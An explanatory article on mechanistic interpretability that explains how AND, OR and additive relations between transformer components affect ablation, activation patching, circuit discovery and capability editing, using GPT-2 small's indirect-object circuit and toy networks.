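# AND-like and OR-like relations between components of neural networks, and what they mean for editing models

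## Components, circuits and interventions in a language model

AND-like and OR-like relations, named after the gates of digital logic, describe how parts of a neural network jointly support a capability. In an AND-like relation, the capability fails if any one of the parts is removed, whereas in an OR-like relation it survives until all of them are removed. These relations concern the effects of intervening on a model's internal parts and are unrelated to how well the model solves logic puzzles. They matter for editing because an engineer who wants to remove one capability from a language model and keep the others can cut a single part in the AND case, but the same cut changes almost nothing in the OR case.

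The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into mechanisms that people can follow.

### A transformer as a graph of components

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers, which begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a running sum of the original encoding and the output of every layer so far.

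Two kinds of component add to the sum. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, and adds to the stream a transformed mixture of what those positions hold; researchers say that it "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms the contents of one position at a time. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel, followed by one MLP block. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream x changes in layer i as follows, where h stands for a head and m for the MLP block:

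xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Aᵢ + mᵢ(xᵢ + Aᵢ), with Aᵢ = hᵢ,₁(xᵢ) + hᵢ,₂(xᵢ) + …

Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, but the effects of those outputs are not necessarily additive. A head's attention weights and an MLP block's response are non-linear functions of what the stream already contains, so a late component's contribution can depend jointly on several earlier ones. Components in series depend on each other even without non-linearity. If a later head only passes on what an earlier head wrote, removing either one stops the signal.

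Because every component takes its input from the shared sum, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first forms part of the input of the second. Most studies treat attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, but researchers can choose any part they can intervene on, down to a single neuron or weight matrix. A circuit is a subgraph, or selection of nodes and edges, that researchers believe produces one behaviour.

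### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit performs one narrow task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Three steps solve the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

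GPT-2 small is tiny compared with today's models, and its mechanisms may not carry over to them. Even so, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes the example as one of its four tasks. Researchers developing new methods for finding circuits still start with it because so much of the answer is already documented.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing its contribution while the rest of the model keeps running. The researcher does this by replacing the component's output, the activation a, with another value ã, and the main difficulty is choosing ã. In the notation of causal inference, running the model M on the input x with this replacement is written M(x | do(a = ã)).

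Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Averaging erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so an ablated head could still carry the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary sentences from the task would have kept the information about repetition, because every such sentence repeats a name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same approach, with a separate mean for each component at each token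 position.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Its advantage is that the component produces this value on some text, unlike zeros and most averages. Optimal ablation, a more recent variant, uses constants learned through optimisation.

The choice between resampling and zeroing can decide which components seem to matter at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a clear example from a small transformer whose weights a compiler set from hand-written rules. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one of its edges only to get the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the edge looks dispensable. The edge looks essential under zeroing, which removes the information.

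The same sensitivity appears in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit by ablating everything outside it, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's score. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable procedures, such as resampling activations instead of averaging them, ablating single edges instead of whole nodes, or ablating all token positions instead of selected ones. The results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of inputs also depends on the ablation and the score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit only together with a rule for what replaces the rest of the model.

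### Clean and corrupted runs

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names, and resample ablation is one form of it. The clean input elicits the behaviour, while the corrupted input is as similar as possible but does not. In the running example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces the corrupted input, because the right answer then becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its activations, runs it on the other while overwriting one activation with the saved value, and measures how much the output changes. A sweep repeats this for every component.

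Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Set beside the simpler ablations, they look like this:

| Intervention | Input of the altered run | Value inserted | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zero | What breaks the behaviour? |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Average over a reference set | What breaks the behaviour? |
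| Noising | Clean | Activation from the corrupted run | What breaks the behaviour? |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Activation from the clean run | What restores the behaviour? |

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. When applied to one component at a time, noising misses components that can substitute for each other, and denoising misses those that work only together.

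Patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, so the corrupted sentence needs to be chosen as carefully as the ablation value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. When they corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three heads that write the answer to the output. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. They also tested an older corruption method, adding random noise to the encoding of a token, and advise against it where a real substitute sentence exists. The noise seems to put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. On clean sentences, the answer-writing heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the right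 name and 0.21 to the wrong one.

### Scoring an effect

"The output has moved" needs a number. For indirect object identification the usual one is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda rescale the score so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

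effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The logit difference is unaffected by components that merely make any name more likely, because these raise both terms. It also suits the architecture, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are roughly linear in that stream, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference can still mislead when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, because a patch that simply damages the model will lower that name's logit, which looks like recovery.

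Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens in the clean run, P, with that in the altered run, Q. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), and it equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. It registers every deviation, in either direction, including many unrelated to the task. Accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right, is less sensitive because it changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. It can miss a component losing half its influence, and it can make a component with a small effect seem decisive if that effect happens to change the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the most direct treatment of AND and OR gates, reports both KL divergence and accuracy.

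Even the unaltered model's measured performance depends on the score used. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but gave the right name an average probability of 49%. Mueller and colleagues took the model's most probable token as its answer and found that 92% of answers were correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts also differ between these papers, so the choice of score does not explain all of the variation.

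### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that alters a component's output only along chosen routes through the graph. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Four induction heads provide much the same signal indirectly. They use information from two previous-token heads, which record at the word after the first "John" that "John" precedes it. (Induction heads are known from other work as the mechanism by which a model continues a repeated sequence, promoting "B" after "A B … A".) At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass the signal to three name-mover heads, steering their attention away from "John". The name movers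 attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

There is good evidence that the name movers copy names. In a test on isolated names, each name mover put the name it received among its five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition signal has two parts, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues scrambled each part separately and found that, in this case, the two contributions roughly add. The logit difference was close to a weighted sum of the two, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity and a mean error of 7% of the normal score.

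Two classes of heads fit this account less well. The two negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. The eight backup name-mover heads contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed.

### Why removing one component at a time misleads

Ablating components one at a time and ranking them by the damage can miss components that matter. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model in which two identical circuits run in parallel, and the model succeeds if either circuit does. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the model scores 1 with both circuits intact, 1 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. Ablating any single component in either circuit therefore has a measured effect of zero, the same as ablating a component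 that does nothing.

The name movers come close to this in a real model, where ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only about 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating one head at a time underestimates the importance of both the regular head and its backup. The backup compensates when the regular head is removed, and the backup itself is not yet contributing in the intact model.

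MLP blocks are a less clear example. Ablating any single block after the first hardly affects GPT-2 small on this task, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all eleven together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, meaning the model gave "John" the higher logit. The blocks may replace one another, but the drop could also be the sum of eleven small losses, or removing so much at once may have left the heads with input they could not use.

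Ablating components in pairs would expose the two-circuit case. This is feasible in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. But three name movers and eight backups make a group of eleven, and the 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, too many to test.

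## What AND, OR and additive relations between components are

The definition of an AND or OR relation must cover every combination of intact and removed components. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on circuit completeness, define the relations for a receiver, a component B that takes input from several senders, A₁, A₂ and so on. In an AND relation, B influences the model's output only if all the senders are intact, while in an OR relation one intact sender is enough. In an additive relation, which they call an ADDER gate, each intact sender contributes its own share of B's influence.

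The toy transformer is small enough to check by hand. It has one layer with two attention heads, and its residual stream holds a single number. Each head writes a constant to the stream, and zero ablation removes it. An activation function then turns x, the sum of what the heads write, into the output. Both heads write 1, except that A₂ writes 1.5 in the additive version. All three activation functions are built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

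| A₁ | A₂ | AND: ReLU(x − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | Additive: ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| intact | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | intact | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND and OR columns are the truth tables of those operations, with "intact" as true and "removed" as false. The additive column takes four different values, so a truth table cannot represent it.

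### The relations as sizes of effects

In a language model the output is a score such as the logit difference, and the relations become statements about how much of the score each removal costs. Write L(A₁) for the drop after removing A₁ alone, and L(A₁, A₂) for the drop after removing both:

- AND: L(A₁, A₂) = L(A₁) = L(A₂), all above zero
- OR: L(A₁) = L(A₂) = 0, but L(A₁, A₂) is above zero
- Additive: L(A₁, A₂) = L(A₁) + L(A₂)

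Subtracting the two single-removal drops from the joint-removal drop distinguishes the three relations. In the toy model, the difference is −1 for AND, because removing either component does all the damage and adding the two single drops counts it twice. It is +1 for OR, because removing only one component does no damage, and 0 for the additive version.

Trained models fit these equations only roughly, and Chen and colleagues treat a negligible effect as no effect. They sorted edges in GPT-2 small into the three types, then removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one.

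The relation between components can also depend on the score. If the additive toy model counts as successful when its output is at least 2, it succeeds only with both heads intact, which is an AND relation. If the threshold is 0.5, either head is enough, which is an OR relation. If the threshold is 1.2, success depends on A₂ alone. A pass-or-fail measure such as accuracy can therefore show an AND or OR relation between components whose contributions to the logit difference are additive.

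Gates can feed into other gates. Chen and colleagues present every circuit as a combination of the three types, but components can also relate in other ways, such as by cancelling each other out.

### Neurons and words as gates

Researchers also use the language of gates for single neurons and for words in the input. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described idealised neurons that compute logical functions. A neuron that fires whenever the sum of its two binary inputs reaches a threshold computes AND if the threshold is 2 and OR if it is 1. "AND" here describes how one neuron responds as its inputs vary, whereas in a relation between components, the researcher varies which parts of the network are removed.

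The two can differ, as recent work on superposition illustrates. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network as computing in superposition when it uses more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a test case, the Universal-AND problem. The task is to build one layer of neurons from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of m true-or-false inputs, when only a few inputs are true at once.

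Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) showed that far fewer are enough. In its construction, each neuron detects whether at least two inputs in a random subset are true. To read off the AND of a given pair, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. For m inputs, the number of neurons grows roughly as m to the power of two thirds. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives a slower rate, roughly the square root of m.

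Such a network computes ANDs, but the neurons that carry a given AND have an additive relation to one another. If the readout averages n neurons, removing one lowers the result by about 1/n. A researcher who found that the network computes "A and B" would therefore be wrong to expect that removing one neuron could stop the computation.

AND and OR can also describe relations between words in the input. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define both kinds of interaction between input variables, which in a text are its words or tokens. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), from the same line of research, gives an example of an AND interaction in the sentence "it was raining cats and dogs outside". The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" may together lead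 a network towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes this effect.

Researchers measure an interaction between words by masking words and reading the output, leaving every component in place. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) points out that the network as a whole behaves as if it contained the AND, although no neuron explicitly models it. An AND between words is also compatible with any relation between components. For example, if two heads each recognised the whole idiom, the words would have an AND relation and the heads an OR relation.

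### Survival and loss are mirror images

The definitions so far concern survival, meaning the conditions under which a capability remains. An engineer who wants to remove a capability needs the conditions for its loss, and De Morgan's laws convert one into the other. Let a₁ stand for "A₁ is intact" and a₂ for "A₂ is intact", and write ∧ for and, ∨ for or, and ¬ for not:

¬(a₁ ∧ a₂) = ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂

¬(a₁ ∨ a₂) = ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂

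A capability that needs both components fails when either is lost, while one that needs only one of the two, no matter which, fails only when both are lost. An AND relation for survival is therefore an OR relation for loss, and an OR relation for survival is an AND relation for loss.

AND and OR relations are easy to mix up, and the introduction to *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relation under both names. The paper presents a method for unlearning, which means making a trained model lose some chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest. It likens one capability to an AND gate because it survives only if several neurons stay unchanged, and another to an OR gate because it might be "forgotten when just one of a group of neurons is edited". The two descriptions match because a capability that needs all its neurons unchanged is lost when any one of them is edited.

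The comparison with an OR gate correctly describes when the capability is lost, since editing either neuron is enough. It is wrong for the paper's formal definitions, which describe when the capability survives, because survival requires both neurons to be intact. A reader who applied the comparison to those definitions would conclude that one edit removes a capability supported by several interchangeable components, when in fact all of them must be removed.

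An appendix to *CLUE* treats the gates consistently. For a capability that the model should keep, it writes an AND gate as a conjunction (all senders must stay) and an OR gate as a disjunction (at least one must stay). For a capability that the model should lose, it swaps the conjunction and disjunction, because unlearning any one input of an AND gate is enough, whereas an OR gate requires unlearning all of them. The main method is also correct, since it writes both circuits in terms of survival and then requires the output of the unwanted one to be false. For an AND gate, this requirement reduces to ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂, so the slip in the introduction does not affect the results.

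Additive relations have no exact counterpart in this logic, because they allow a capability to partly survive. *CLUE* treats them as AND relations in the capability to keep, where every contributor must stay to preserve the full score, and as OR relations in the capability to remove, where every contributor must go to bring the score to zero. An engineer who only wanted to halve the score could remove fewer contributors, but a true-or-false formula can't represent that option.

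### Path sets and cut sets

Most capabilities that depend on more than two components mix these relations, so the labels AND and OR aren't enough to describe them. Reliability engineers, who study whether a machine keeps working as its parts fail, describe such mixtures with path sets and cut sets. A path set is a set of components whose presence is enough for the machine to work, and a cut set is a set whose removal is enough to stop it. Either is minimal if it contains no smaller set of the same kind.

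Take a capability that survives if (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃. It has two minimal path sets, {A₁, A₂} and {A₃}. De Morgan's laws give the condition for its loss:

¬[(a₁ ∧ a₂) ∨ a₃] = (¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂) ∧ ¬a₃ = (¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₃) ∨ (¬a₂ ∧ ¬a₃)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {A₁, A₃} and {A₂, A₃}. Removing any one component leaves the capability in place, so ablating components one at a time shows no effect. A₃ belongs to both minimal cut sets, so every successful edit must remove it along with A₁ or A₂.

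An edit must change at least as many components as the smallest cut set contains, here two. This minimum is one for a pure AND relation among n components and n for a pure OR relation. Path sets give a quick lower limit, because if a capability has k path sets and no two share a component, an edit must change at least one component in each. These counts hold if an edit completely disables each component it changes, and they don't reflect whatever else those components do for the model.

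Some systems can't be described by nested AND and OR gates unless a component appears more than once. One example is the "bridge", a standard five-part system that Huseby and Dahl work through in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course. Its minimal path sets are {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}, and its minimal cut sets are {1, 2}, {4, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Component 3 links two otherwise separate routes. The lists of path and cut sets describe the bridge completely. The smallest edits that disable the system don't involve component 3, since it appears only in the cut sets of three.

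### Circuits and the sets that block them

Path sets determine cut sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and the cut sets are the hitting sets of the path sets. A cut set must include a component from every path set, because the capability survives if any path set is left intact. Any set that does so is a cut set, because removing it leaves no path set whole. In the example above, a set that hits both {A₁, A₂} and {A₃} must contain A₃ and at least one of A₁ and A₂, so the minimal cut sets are {A₁, A₃} and {A₂, A₃}.

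*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same duality, which builds on earlier work by Reiter, to explanations of a classifier's predictions. The minimal sets of input features that guarantee a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sets of features whose change can overturn it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) extend the idea from input features to components. They start from any yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful, such as a limit on its KL divergence from the full model. A faithful circuit corresponds to a path set. A cut set corresponds to what they call a blocking set, a group of components that includes at least one member of every faithful circuit.

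Their theorem applies when adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property called monotonicity. In that case, a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and a smallest hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

The proof of the first half uses monotonicity, under which a group of components is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full model breaks faithfulness. Let C be a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets. If C were unfaithful, the components outside C would form a blocking set that C does not hit, contradicting its definition, so C is faithful. Now suppose some faithful circuit D were smaller than C. Since C is a smallest hitting set, D must contain no component of some blocking set B. By monotonicity, D would stay faithful if we added every other component outside B. But removing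 B from the full model breaks faithfulness, so no faithful circuit is smaller than C.

The smallest blocking set matters most for editing, because it is the smallest edit that destroys the capability. Finding it from the minimal faithful circuits requires all of them, but most search methods return only one. An engineer who knew only of the circuit {A₃} would edit A₃ and leave {A₁, A₂} working. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem for comparisons between tasks. Because redundant components can form an OR gate, simply intersecting two tasks' circuits gives a biased picture of which components the tasks compete for.

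Hadad and colleagues use the first half to search for small circuits. Their algorithm removes single components, then pairs, then larger groups, and records each group whose removal breaks the model. A smallest hitting set of the groups recorded so far is never larger than the smallest faithful circuit. If that set is also faithful, it is a smallest circuit, and the search ends. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but modern solvers are often fast.

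### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, and the word can promise very different things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings with a network of six nodes. It takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines its nodes with XOR (written ⊕), which yields 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

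Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
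| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output. Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal. The full set of six nodes is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

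A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal because components can cancel each other's effects. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone from {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. If we only test single removals, all three nodes look necessary, as they would in an AND relation, even though the circuit doesn't need v₂ and v₃.

With OR relations, a circuit can be subset-minimal (no component can be removed) without being cardinally minimal (no working circuit has fewer components). Researchers often find circuits by greedy search, which considers the components one at a time and discards each one that the circuit can work without. Applied to (A₁ AND A₂) OR A₃, it ends with {A₃} if it considers A₁ first, and with {A₁, A₂} if it considers A₃ first. Both results are subset-minimal, but only {A₃} is cardinally minimal.

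### Why the guarantees need monotonicity

Capabilities that consist only of AND and OR relations are monotone, meaning that restoring a component can help but never harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. If the search kept a component because removing it would have broken the circuit at that point, removing it from the smaller final circuit would break that circuit too.

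The XOR network violates the condition because {v₁} is faithful, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} is faithful again. Removing any one of the nodes v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the hitting-set algorithm records five blocking sets of one node each. The smallest set that hits them all is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. This set is faithful, so the algorithm stops and returns it as the smallest circuit, even though {v₁} alone is faithful.

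Without monotonicity, removing more components can also undo an edit. Removing v₁ from the network destroys the output x₂, but removing v₂ and v₄ as well restores it, because the remaining nodes v₃ and v₅ give x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. This cannot happen in a monotone system, where adding components to a cut set always gives another cut set. Reliability engineers also require monotonicity. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)*, a teaching text, calls a system coherent if every component matters and restoring one never stops the system from working, and it limits its results to coherent systems.

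Monotonicity can fail in ordinary arithmetic as well as in cases like XOR that may look contrived. Hadad and colleagues give a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so greedy search keeps them all, even though the first two cancel and the third alone gives the same output. Language models contain components that oppose each other in a similar way, such as the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which make the right answer less likely.

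Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by making the test of faithfulness stricter. A circuit must match the full model within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous range and for every value the removed components can take within a second range. The second range must include the values those components would have if left intact. Restoring a component then produces only cases that the circuit has already passed.

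The argument also holds only if every mixture of activations from different inputs could arise from a single input. This is a strong assumption for a deep network, because activations in earlier layers determine those in later ones.

The stricter test is also slow, because it requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers a whole range of inputs, while the usual approach checks only a sample. On a digit classifier with 31 neurons, finding a circuit with a proven guarantee over the input range took about ten minutes on average, compared with a third of a second with sampling. But only 19% of the sampled circuits held up over that range. Hadad and colleagues also looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the same classifier. These sets gave a lower limit on circuit size, and some of the circuits from greedy search were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller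 circuit would have passed the test. All four of their networks process images, and the largest has 72 components. Current verification tools cannot handle the leading language models.

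## Telling the relations apart by removing and restoring activations

Removing components one at a time doesn't distinguish an input of an OR relation from a component that plays no part in the task. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching in the opposite direction reveals the difference. They consider a component C that takes input from A and B, and patch one component at a time.

If C needs both of its inputs, A and B, noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If either input is enough for C, denoising finds both, because restoring one restores the behaviour, while noising finds neither, because the other input is still clean. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND relations among components in series, such as a head that reads what an earlier head wrote, and OR relations among components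 in parallel, such as a regular head and its backup.

Their worked example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising finds the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything upstream.

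Patching along single routes shows the same asymmetry. Making two routes clean, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the behaviour, so denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit. To preserve the behaviour while corrupting everything else, the route from the head to the neuron must stay clean too, so noising identifies the whole circuit.

### Losses and gains in the toy network

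Chen and colleagues use the asymmetry to label edges and check the method on the two-head toy transformer. The sum x of the heads' outputs is 2 in the clean run (2.5 in the additive version) and 0 in the corrupted run, where zero ablation removes both heads.

| | AND: ReLU(x − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | Additive: ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the clean run | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Loss from removing A₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
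| Gain from restoring A₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the clean x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope at the corrupted x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The losses and gains connect directly to the definitions. Write G(A₁) for the gain from restoring A₁ alone in the corrupted run, and L for the loss from removing components in the clean run. Removing both heads takes the output from its clean value to its corrupted value. If A₂ goes first, that step costs L(A₂). The network then has only A₁ intact, so removing A₁ costs exactly what restoring it would gain:

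L(A₁, A₂) = L(A₂) + G(A₁)

Subtracting both single losses from each side gives

L(A₁, A₂) − L(A₁) − L(A₂) = G(A₁) − L(A₁)

The difference on the left-hand side separates the three relations. With two senders, comparing a single component's gain and loss therefore gives the same answer as removing the pair. With more senders, the comparison covers only the cases where the other components are all intact or all corrupted. It can miss a relation that matters only when some of the others are intact and some are corrupted, such as a majority gate that needs any two of three senders.

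### Estimating effects from slopes

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components, and patching each one takes a separate run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace these runs with an estimate from calculus. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in an edge's activation e by the slope of the score S in the clean run:

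effect of corrupting e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂S/∂e

The method computes this estimate for every edge at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, and keeps the edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value.

In the toy OR gate, x is 2 in the clean run. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat from x = 1 upwards, so its slope there is 0 and the estimate for either head is (0 − 1) · 0 = 0. In the corrupted run, x is 0 and the slope is 1, so the estimated gain from restoring either head is (1 − 0) · 1 = 1. The results are reversed for the AND gate. Its function, ReLU(x − 1), has a slope of 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so EAP finds both heads when noising and neither when denoising.

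In the additive version, the corrupted x is at the corner of ReLU(x), where the slope is 1 to the right and 0 to the left. Restoring a head moves x to the right, so the relevant slope is 1, which is the value in the table. Common software returns a slope of 0 at the corner, which anyone reproducing the toy model can avoid by shifting the corner slightly.

All these estimates equal the true effects of patching one head. EAP misses the OR inputs because it tests each head with the other intact, so a more accurate estimate of the same quantity would miss them too. In trained models, the approximation also introduces errors. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with measured effects in a small attention-only transformer that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. EAP also fails if the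 score is the KL divergence from the clean run, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, where every slope is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used scores such as the logit difference.

Averaging slopes over several points avoids the problem of the flat region. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the same function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line between the two inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the idea to edges, averaging over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

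The averaged slope recovers OR inputs but no longer distinguishes them from AND inputs. Suppose we gradually restore both toy heads together, so that x rises steadily from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second in the OR gate, and the reverse in the AND gate. It averages ½ either way, so every head in both gates scores ½. Starting from the other end gives the same scores because the path is the same.

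### Greedy search and learned masks

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Two other families of search methods remove edges cumulatively, which changes what they recover.

The standard example of greedy search is ACDC. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate the patching that researchers had done by hand. ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input, replacing each component's incoming edges one at a time with corrupted activations. If replacing an edge increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves that edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge and keeps it in the circuit.

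When ACDC searches the toy OR gate, corrupting A₁ leaves the output at 1, so ACDC permanently removes A₁. Corrupting A₂ then changes both x and the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps A₂. The search recovers only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order. In the AND gate, corrupting either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps both.

For denoising, Chen and colleagues run the same procedure in reverse. They start from the corrupted run, restore one clean activation at a time, and leave it in place if the output barely changes. In the AND gate, restoring A₁ has no effect, so A₁ stays restored and is left out of the circuit. Restoring A₂ then raises the output to 1, so the circuit contains only A₂. In the OR gate, restoring either component alone changes the output, so the circuit contains both.

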